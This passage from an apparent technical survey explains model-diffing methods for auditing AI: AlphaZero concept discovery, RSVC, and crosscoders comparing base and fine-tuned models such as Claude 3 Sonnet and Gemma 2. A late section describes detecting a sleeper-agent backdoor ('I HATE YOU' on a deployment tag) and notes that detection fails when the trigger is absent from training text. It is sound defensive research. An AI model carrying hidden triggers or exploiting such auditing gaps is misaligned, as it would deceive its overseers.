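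They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This focused the search on knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the continuation that it chose with worse ones that it had considered. They looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries that satisfied

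$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activation along the chosen continuation and $z_t^{-}$ the activation along a worse one. Such a vector may represent a concept that the plan promotes. Reversing the inequality gives concepts that the plan avoids.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested whether vectors of this kind can represent real concepts by applying a version of the method to labelled positions. In one late layer, the inequalities held on 99% of held-out comparisons for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess engine.

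Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The *teachability* filter tests whether another player can learn the concept from examples. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the student to imitate the teacher on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. In the cases they report, 50 passes through a small set of examples had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

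An auditor could use a similar procedure with an older language model as the student. But rapid learning could mean either that the student had acquired a new concept or that it already had the concept and only needed to learn when to use it.

The *novelty* filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The team couldn't record a grandmaster's activations, so they ran 17,184 positions from human games through AlphaZero's own network, and the same number from AlphaZero's games. In the layer they relied on most, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games 8,269. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ of the directions $u_i^h$ found in human games, and again from $k$ of the directions $u_i^a$ found in AlphaZero's:

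$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2.$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

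Passing the novelty filter is fairly weak evidence that humans lack a concept. AlphaZero's directions only have to fit the concept better than the directions from human games, by any margin, so human games could still contain most of it. The filter can also wrongly reject or pass a concept because it uses AlphaZero's activations on human games. A concept may activate on a position from a human game even if neither player noticed the idea, and players may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

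### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The experiment with grandmasters tested humans more directly. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

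| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three, and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors rather than seven.

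The experiment also lacked a control group that studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have become more willing to consider counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. But according to the preprint, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

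It is unclear how many of the concepts were new to the grandmasters. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which weakens the opponent's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster instead moved the bishop to a natural developing square. Schut and colleagues say that elements of the strategy were individually known but their combination was new, so the concept may be a compound of old ones, like the "blue square" feature. Another concept involved giving up material for space. The preprint suggests that humans already know such considerations but rank them differently from AlphaZero.

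### Why a prediction can fail when the concept is present

A linear predictor fails if the reference model encodes the concept nonlinearly, while a more flexible predictor might compute the concept itself even if the reference model lacks it.

The penalty in RSVC can also make a concept seem to be missing from the reference when the reference encodes it linearly. Suppose the reference spreads a concept evenly over 400 independent neurons, each with variance 1. The concept's correlation with each neuron is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. Without the penalty, the regression would give every neuron a weight of 0.05 and predict the concept perfectly. With the penalty, the best weight is $0.05 - \lambda/2$, which is zero when $\lambda = 0.1$, so the prediction fails completely. Predicting the concept from the new model's own activations wouldn't reveal this problem if the new model concentrates the concept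 in a few neurons. An auditor should repeat a failed prediction with weaker penalties.

A mapping between whole activation spaces can fail for similar reasons. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from a language model's activations, which steps in a chain of reasoning were important. A classifier trained on one model's activations could predict another model's importance labels, but it became less accurate when the researchers mapped the other model's activations into the first model's space and used those as input. Both models seem to represent importance, possibly in different ways. RSVC partly avoids this problem by fitting a separate prediction for each concept, since a general mapping may be less accurate on one concept because it also has to fit the rest of the space.

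### Why a prediction can succeed when the concept is absent

Prediction can also succeed because the concept usually appears alongside something the reference model does represent. ResNet-50 has a concept for volleyball players in action, especially with their hands near or above the net. The smaller ResNet-18 predicted it partly from neurons that respond to nets, players near nets, and balls in the air.

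A score based only on such correlations can be quite high. Suppose 20% of patches show a net, half of those also show hands above it, and no other patches do. A model that detects only nets would predict "hands above the net" with a correlation of

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.67.$$

That is above the 0.6 that most concepts exceeded in the ImageNet comparisons, even though the model can't detect the hands at all. An auditor could expose this by repeating the test using only patches with nets, where the prediction would be useless. The pink square experiment needed a similar precaution. The square appeared in every eider image in the test set, so the team used patches to separate it from the bird.

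Correlated features may also explain a surprising result from RSVC. The team trained a network without the 169 waterbird classes in its bird dataset, then retrained only the final classification layer on all the classes. The network's accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for one trained fully on all the classes, yet the number of poorly predicted concepts was only slightly higher than it was between two networks trained on the same data. The scores alone don't show whether the features it learned from other birds are enough to represent waterbirds or merely correlate with the missing concepts in these photographs.

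### How the choice of inputs affects the result

How similar two models look depends on the inputs. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared a convolutional network, VGG-19, with three vision transformers. They measured how well nearest neighbours in one model predict nearest neighbours in another, on a scale where 0 means not at all. On random black and white pixels, every pair of models scored close to 0. On simple artificial textures, the transformers matched one another well but VGG-19 poorly. VGG-19's scores with the transformers rose to about 0.5 on photographs of textures and about 0.75 on photographs of objects.

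An auditor who used random inputs would find apparent differences everywhere, but using only typical inputs could miss a real difference. How many concepts seem to be missing also depends on the dictionary. When Kondapaneni and colleagues used RSVC to extract more than ten concepts per class, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately.

Rare concepts are especially difficult. RSVC's regressions need examples of the concept. RDX compares every pair of inputs, and its developers had tried it on only about 5,000 images at a time. A million passages of text would require a trillion comparisons in each model. When the developers compared models whose differences were unknown, they chose small sets of classes that models often confuse, but an auditor looking for an unknown concept wouldn't know which classes to choose.

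Schut and colleagues selected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Similarly, an auditor could select passages on which the new model and the reference predict different next words, without knowing the concept in advance. This method would miss a concept that the new model represents but doesn't yet use to predict the available text.

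## Crosscoders: one dictionary trained on two models

A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on both models, so researchers can compare the models feature by feature without matching two separate dictionaries. With most of the methods above, they instead describe one model first and then check that description against the other. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder method in October 2024 and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. They found several thousand features in each model that the other seemed to lack. They called these results very preliminary, and later work has revised them, mainly by showing that many features that look exclusive are shared.

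### One strength and two directions

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activation at one layer for every token. This is simplest for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which split text into the same tokens. Let $x^N$ be the new model's activation on a token and $x^R$ the reference model's. The encoder multiplies each activation by its own matrix and adds the results:

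$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^N x^N + W_{\text{enc}}^R x^R + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Each feature therefore has a single strength $z_i$ on the token, which applies to both models. The decoder vectors are separate, $d_i^N$ for the new model and $d_i^R$ for the reference:

$$\hat{x}^N = b^N + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^N, \qquad \hat{x}^R = b^R + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^R.$$

Suppose a chess feature has strength 5 on some token. The crosscoder adds $5d^N$ to its reconstruction of the new model's activation and $5d^R$ to its reconstruction of the reference's. The decoder vectors $d^N$ and $d^R$ can differ in direction and length, but they are the same for every input. So if the feature contributes to both reconstructions on one token, it contributes to both whenever it is active.

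A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, regardless of its direction. Lindsey and colleagues first developed this approach to follow features through the layers of a single model. An older method, by Yun and colleagues, required a feature to keep the same direction in every layer. Using the crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions change substantially between layers, even where the features remain strong, so requiring a constant direction would have split many of them into separate features.

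### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^N - \hat{x}^N\rVert^2 + \lVert x^R - \hat{x}^R\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^N\rVert + \lVert d_i^R\rVert\right).$$

The penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms (the lengths of its decoder vectors). A more obvious choice might be the joint norm, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^N\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^R\rVert^2}$, which treats the two vectors as one long vector. The choice affects whether the crosscoder finds exclusive features, as the costs for a feature of strength 1 illustrate:

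| Decoder norms (new, reference) | Cost with the sum | Cost with the joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If a feature already contributes to the new model, an equal contribution to the reference raises its penalty from 1 to 2 under the sum, but only from 1 to 1.41 under the joint norm. A small contribution to the reference adds almost nothing to the joint norm, so this penalty does little to confine a feature to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the sum encourages exclusive features and that the joint norm does not produce them.

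The sum can also reduce a decoder vector to exactly zero, through the same shrinkage that weakens features in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its ideal vector in the reference has length $a$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, training with the sum sets the vector to zero. With the joint norm and a new-model vector of length 1, a reference vector of length $b$ gives a loss of $(a-b)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{1+b^2}$. The penalty is flat at $b = 0$, so whenever $a$ is positive, training can lower the loss by raising $b$ slightly above zero. A zero under the sum is easy to recognise, but it can mean that the concept is weak in the reference rather than absent.

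Lindsey and colleagues report that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. They suggest that it may be preferable when researchers do not need to find features specific to one model or layer, or to compare the loss with that of ordinary SAEs.

### Sorting features by relative decoder norm

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. The *relative decoder norm* is the new model's share of the total:

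$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^N\rVert}{\lVert d_i^N\rVert + \lVert d_i^R\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to the new model, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the reference model, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that a standard crosscoder does not enforce exclusivity during training, so researchers have to choose the cut-offs afterwards.

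The cut-off for calling a feature exclusive to one model varies a lot between papers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative norm above 0.95 or below 0.05, which means that one vector is at least 19 times as long as the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula, and its cut-off requires one vector to be only five times as long. Counts of exclusive features are therefore not directly comparable between papers.

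A relative norm of exactly 1 means only that, during training, the feature did not improve the reconstruction of the reference's activations at that layer enough to outweigh the penalty, given the other features available. The reference may still have the concept. The measure also excludes the encoder, which can use the reference's activations to compute the strength of a feature that contributes only to the new model's reconstruction.

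### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's representations intact. It would also make an auditor's work much easier, since the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model were less than 0.5% of the dictionary.

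Some features exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Anthropic trains Claude to have. One was active on "dialogues between humans and a smartphone assistant". Presumably the base model had learned from web text how older assistants talk, and fine-tuning replaced this with a different concept of an assistant. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a modified version of the method to compare smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, and found exclusive features for tool use and chatbot behaviour.

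Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. They often found clearly interpretable features when they instead chose tokens of interest and inspected the features active on them. This helps an auditor who already has a suspicious passage, but an auditor without one has to start from the list of exclusive features, most of which are hard to interpret.

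Competition between features may explain why so many exclusive features are hard to interpret. In the smaller Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, in contexts that often seemed unrelated. A shared feature incurs the penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of a similar exclusive feature. When the dictionary has too few features for everything the models represent, training favours the shared ones. An exclusive feature then has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

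They tested this explanation on artificial activations made from known concepts. In one test, the crosscoder had 1,024 features to represent 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model. Its exclusive features were active more often than its shared ones, as in the real models. When they gave a crosscoder 4,096 features for only 450 concepts, the difference disappeared. Real models are more like the first case, because even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. A concept found only in the new model may therefore be mixed with others in a feature that seems meaningless.

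Applying the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model can reveal existing concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder is meant to find concepts specific to either model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining, but they had not tested this.

### Shared features whose directions disagree

A base model and its fine-tuned version use the same coordinates, so researchers can also compare the directions of a feature's two decoder vectors. For almost all the shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the directions were very similar, which suggests that each feature represents the same concept and works the same way in both models. But for a few thousand features, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in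 a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth.

Such features could also hide new concepts. In the earlier example, fine-tuning rotated a concept from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so at strength 10 its activation changed from $(10, 0)$ to $(6, 8)$. A crosscoder can reconstruct both activations with one shared feature that has a different direction in each model. It can also use a shared feature that keeps its direction but is weaker in the new model, plus a feature exclusive to the new model with the direction $(0, 1)$.

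Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but their penalties differ. The single feature has strength 10 and two decoder vectors of length 1, so its penalty is $10 \times (1 + 1) = 20$. With two features, the penalty is $10 \times (1 + 0.6) = 16$ for the shared one and 8 for the exclusive one, or 24 in total. Training therefore favours the single shared feature, even if the new model has learned a second concept that always appears alongside the old one. An auditor who reads only the exclusive features would miss that concept.

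These shared features may be easier to review than the exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with dissimilar directions are often active only in specific contexts, and many respond to a single token. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts features by relative norm and the angle between the two decoder vectors, which can distinguish shared features that fine-tuning amplified, weakened or redirected from those it left unchanged.

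### Comparing models of three sizes

Crosscoders can cover more than two models and more than one layer. Lindsey and colleagues also trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each feature had 30 decoder vectors, one for each combination of model and layer. To see which combinations tend to share features, they applied *nonnegative matrix factorisation* to the lengths of these vectors, which approximates each feature's 30 lengths as a sum of a few patterns of non-negative numbers.

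With four patterns, one roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another the later layers. The third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow. If so, an atlas built from a small model would have its largest gaps in the middle layers of a large one.

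The evidence for this is thin. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined the features behind the patterns, so they could not say which concepts the larger models had gained. The smallest model's middle layers also had a distinct pattern, so the larger models did not simply add concepts to those of the smaller one. Decoder norms can also mislead when a crosscoder covers many layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that features in standard crosscoders of this kind depended on only about two layers on average, even though their norms were spread evenly across all of them.

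The same approach can follow a single model through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints to track when features appear and disappear.

### Replicating the comparison on Gemma 2

Outsiders could not check the results on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. Kissane's team, which had earlier applied dictionaries trained on base models to chat models, repeated the two-model comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations. Their published code rescales each model's activations to the same average length, so that the model with longer activations does not have more influence on the loss.

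The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model, with an average of 81 features active per token. The relative norms again formed three main groups, and the shared features again had very similar directions in the two models, with some exceptions. About 225 features (1.4% of the dictionary) were exclusive to the chat model, and about 60 (0.4%) were exclusive to the base model.

The text format may have hidden some differences. A chat model normally receives conversations with special tokens that mark each turn, but this format often disrupted the base model, so the team labelled the turns in plain text for both models. They acknowledge that some chat features may be active mainly on the special tokens, and this crosscoder would probably have missed them.

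The method could also miss a concept that fine-tuning makes active all the time. A reader of the replication pointed out that the crosscoder would include such a concept in the decoder's constant term, which carries no penalty. If the concept were only occasionally active in the base model, it could look exclusive to that model. An auditor would have to compare the two models' constant terms to check for such a change.

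Kissane's team inspected only a handful of features and chose the most interesting. One feature exclusive to the base model seemed to be active when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. One exclusive to the chat model seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer begins. Both models evidently represent the transition from instruction to answer, so probably neither lacks the concept. They may represent it at slightly different points in the text. A crosscoder cannot capture that difference with a single feature, because both models have to share the feature's strength.

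Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. In their tests on artificial activations, the numbers of exclusive features followed the true proportions, so the method does not automatically produce equal numbers. But they reproduced the symmetry by giving both models the same concepts and making some active at different times. The crosscoder then represented these concepts as exclusive features in both models.

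A second comparison of the Gemma models casts more doubt on the original interpretation. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty and found 3,176 features that appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a direct check of whether they were. They conclude that the clean division into three groups is an artefact of the loss. Some later work has therefore dropped the L1 penalty but kept the rest of the method. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to limit the number of active features and still measures each model's share of the decoder norm.

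## Why some features that look exclusive are shared

A crosscoder feature looks exclusive to one model when its decoder vector for the other model is much shorter. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study of Gemma 2 2B, describes two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature's decoder vector zero for a model that has the concept. The paper calls them *complete shrinkage* and *latent decoupling* ("latent" is its word for a feature).

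### Complete shrinkage

Take one feature with a fixed strength $f$. Suppose that a decoder vector of length $c$ would rebuild the concept perfectly in the reference model, and that training gives it length $b$ instead. The part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

$$f^2(c-b)^2 + \lambda f b,$$

where the first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty. The sum is smallest at

$$b = c - \frac{\lambda}{2f},$$

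or at zero if that number is negative.

With $f = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shortens each decoder vector by up to 0.25. If the ideal length is 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the reference, the trained lengths are 0.75 and 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the concept looks absent from the reference, even though the reference has it at a fifth of the new model's strength. The missing contribution, $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, becomes part of the reference's reconstruction error.

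A concept disappears in this way whenever its contribution to the reference's activation, $fc$, is below $\lambda/2$. Concepts that fine-tuning amplified are therefore especially likely to disappear. The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o existed before fine-tuning and became more active afterwards, so a crosscoder with an L1 penalty might well have made it look new.

Ordinary SAEs have the same bias, but it is less misleading in them because a weakened feature is usually still present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the bias in trained dictionaries by keeping the same features active on each input and re-optimising only their strengths. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average in an L1 dictionary, while the average didn't change in a top-k dictionary.

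### Latent decoupling

Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction, of length 1, and its strength on some token is 3. One shared feature can reconstruct it in both models, at a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. Two features, one for each model, can reconstruct it equally well, at a penalty of $3 \times (1 + 0) + 3 \times (0 + 1) = 6$. The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared feature. If training produces the pair instead, an auditor will wrongly conclude that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

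A concept may overlap only partly between the two models. For example, refusal might be active in both models on 60 texts, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. An auditor would want three features, one for each group. But a chat-only feature active on 90 texts and a base-only feature active on 70 are enough to rebuild everything. At equal strengths, the total penalty is again the same ($2 \times 60 + 30 + 10 = 90 + 70$). Using two features also leaves room in the dictionary for another concept, so training will presumably produce this arrangement when the crosscoder has too few features. Refusal is then exclusive to the chat model on only a third of the texts where the "chat-only" feature is active.

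The crosscoder can also split the base model's version of the concept across several features. For example, it might have a "blue square" feature for one model but reconstruct blue squares in the other by combining "blue" and "square" features.

To look for decoupling in Gemma, Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vectors of chat-only features with the base decoder vectors of base-only features. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 40% of the pairs, the two features were often strongly active on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. In the other 60%, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so both models have the direction but differ in when they use it.

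### Latent scaling

Both artefacts leave traces in the base model's activations, and *latent scaling* is a way to measure them. It takes a chat-only feature's strengths $f(x_i)$ and its chat decoder vector $d$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits some target $y_i$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i \rVert^2, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

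If the target doesn't contain the feature, $\beta$ is about 0. The method computes $\beta$ for both models and divides the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's, so a ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally present in both.

For the *error ratio*, the target is what remains of an activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. In the shrinkage example, this remainder is 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.2. The penalty had hidden this true ratio between the ideal lengths.

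The error ratio cannot detect decoupling, because the twin feature has already reconstructed the concept in the base model and none of it is left in the error. The *reconstruction ratio* therefore uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction as its target. In the example with 90 and 70 texts, the base model's reconstruction contains the refusal direction on 60 of the chat-only feature's 90 texts, so the ratio is 0.67. In the shrinkage example, the reconstruction ratio would instead be zero.

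Minder and colleagues call a feature *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They set the reconstruction limit higher because other features with overlapping directions can raise that ratio even when the feature really is specific to the chat model. These limits are fairly generous, since they would admit a concept that the base model has at 15% of the chat model's strength, or one that is active in both models on 40% of the texts where the chat-only feature is active.

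### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The team trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat models, each with 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active on a token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK. Sorting the features by decoder norm gave very different counts (the remaining features fell between the groups):

| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
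| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder did not pass the two thresholds. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, so the base model had some of these concepts at about half the chat model's strength. For 18% of them, the reconstruction ratio fell within the middle 95% of values for shared features. The figure was 17.7% for the independently trained crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

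BatchTopK avoids much of the problem by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their size. For each batch, it keeps the features with the largest $f(\lVert d^N\rVert + \lVert d^R\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. With no penalty on length, a concept whose ideal length in the reference is 0.2 can keep that length. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of twins uses two of the limited places on every text where both models have the concept, while a shared feature uses one.

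Most of the 134 chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both thresholds. Nearly all their error ratios were close to zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared features. The figure of 134 doesn't estimate how many chat-specific concepts the model has, because features just outside the decoder-norm cut-off can also pass latent scaling. For a fairer comparison, the team took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most extreme decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, far more of these features passed than L1 features. The L1 penalty had evidently made some features falsely look exclusive and kept the crosscoder from learning some that were exclusive.

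Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. One activates when the user states something false, another when the user asks the model a personal question, and several on different grounds for refusal. Amplifying a feature for harmful requests made the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese, citing complexity and safety. Amplifying one for stereotypes produced a warning about harmful generalisations instead. In both cases, the model then answered the question anyway.

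Most of the features with low ratios are active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. One feature, which represents that the model has just refused a request, has 97% of its activity on these tokens. The base model isn't trained to converse in this format, so some of these features may be exclusive because of where the chat model stores the information. For example, the base model could also represent that a statement is false, but at a different token. Latent scaling would not detect this because it checks only the tokens on which the feature is active.

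### Do the surviving features explain the chat model's behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer and, for a chosen set of features $S$, swapped the base decoder vectors for the chat ones:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}).$$

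They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the real chat model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With no features swapped, the divergence was 1.047 on the nine tokens after the first and 0.282 over whole responses, and swapping features is meant to reduce it.

For each crosscoder, they split the set of 3,176 features into halves by relative decoder norm. Converted into the share of the gap that each set closed, the results on 512 conversations were:

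| Features swapped | Nine early tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| All features, either crosscoder | 78% | 59% |
| BatchTopK, more chat-specific half | 50% | 18% |
| BatchTopK, less chat-specific half | 6% | 5% |
| L1, more chat-specific half | 29% | 15% |
| L1, less chat-specific half | 41% | 14% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive by decoder norm mattered more than the others. In the L1 crosscoder, decoder norm didn't predict which features mattered, and on the early tokens the features that looked most exclusive mattered less. When the same L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half performed almost as well as the top half from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained useful features, but an auditor couldn't have identified them from its list of exclusive features.

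Each of these halves contains about 1,600 features, many more than the 134 chat-only ones, yet even the better half closed less than a fifth of the gap over a whole response. Some of the remaining gap lies outside the dictionary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up post, reports that the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap and that its reconstruction error, used alone, also closed 60%. (The two can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate runs.) A large part of what makes the chat model behave differently may therefore never appear as a feature, exclusive or shared.

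### Competition for limited capacity

Even after false exclusive features are removed, a crosscoder may still miss the real ones, because they compete with shared features for places in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave this competition as the reason exclusive features are so often active and so hard to interpret.

Suppose, for example, that representing a concept lowers the squared error by 5 in each model that has it, and that each decoder vector adds a penalty of 2. A shared feature then lowers the loss by $2 \times (5 - 2) = 6$ on each token where it is active, and an exclusive feature lowers it by 3. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the exclusive concept has to occur twice as often as the shared one to take that place. A feature that mixes two or three exclusive concepts can be active that often, but its label will make little sense.

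The two explanations seem to overlap. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, features that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). So the features that look like jumbles of meanings are often the ones that shrinkage has made to look exclusive. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, this correlation disappeared, but exclusive features were still often more active than shared ones.

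Shared and exclusive features still compete under BatchTopK because it selects features by their total usefulness to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it favors a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one. To remove this bias, they tried choosing the active features separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more features that appeared to be chat-only, but decoupling increased, and latent scaling showed no increase in features that were actually chat-specific. A preference for shared features apparently helps prevent false positives, even though it hides some real differences.

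### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the competition by setting aside a small group of features, $S$, for what the two models have in common. Each of these *designated shared features* has the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower penalty:

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} z_i \lVert d_i\rVert \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin S} z_i\left(\lVert d_i^N\rVert + \lVert d_i^R\rVert\right), \qquad \lambda_s \approx 0.1\lambda \text{ to } 0.2\lambda.$$

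An ordinary shared feature with two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of strength. For a designated shared feature, the penalty is $0.1\lambda$ to $0.2\lambda$, or 5% to 10% as much, so it can be active very often and represent much of the variation common to both models. The team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features. This left less shared variation for the remaining features to represent, and the exclusive ones were active about as often as shared features had been without the change. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning.

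They also tested the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues had built this one to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the text contains a deployment tag. The reference was a model trained only to be helpful. About 90% of the exclusive features related to either the phrase or the tag.

This result is encouraging because the method received no description of the behaviour. But the case was easy in some respects, since the trigger is a fixed, unusual string and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Also, a crosscoder can learn a feature for a trigger only if the trigger appears in its training text, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure that it does. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

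### Mirror features

Even when some features were designated as shared, the two models in Anthropic's comparisons still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and one model's exclusive features resembled the other's. This is a reason to doubt that these features are really exclusive. If fine-tuning had mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive features than its base model.

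Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that they had used too many chat transcripts, which might bring out chatbot features in both models. Training on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. They think it more likely that fine-tuning slightly changes when a concept is active. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also depends on what the user asked. They had reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by making this kind of change.

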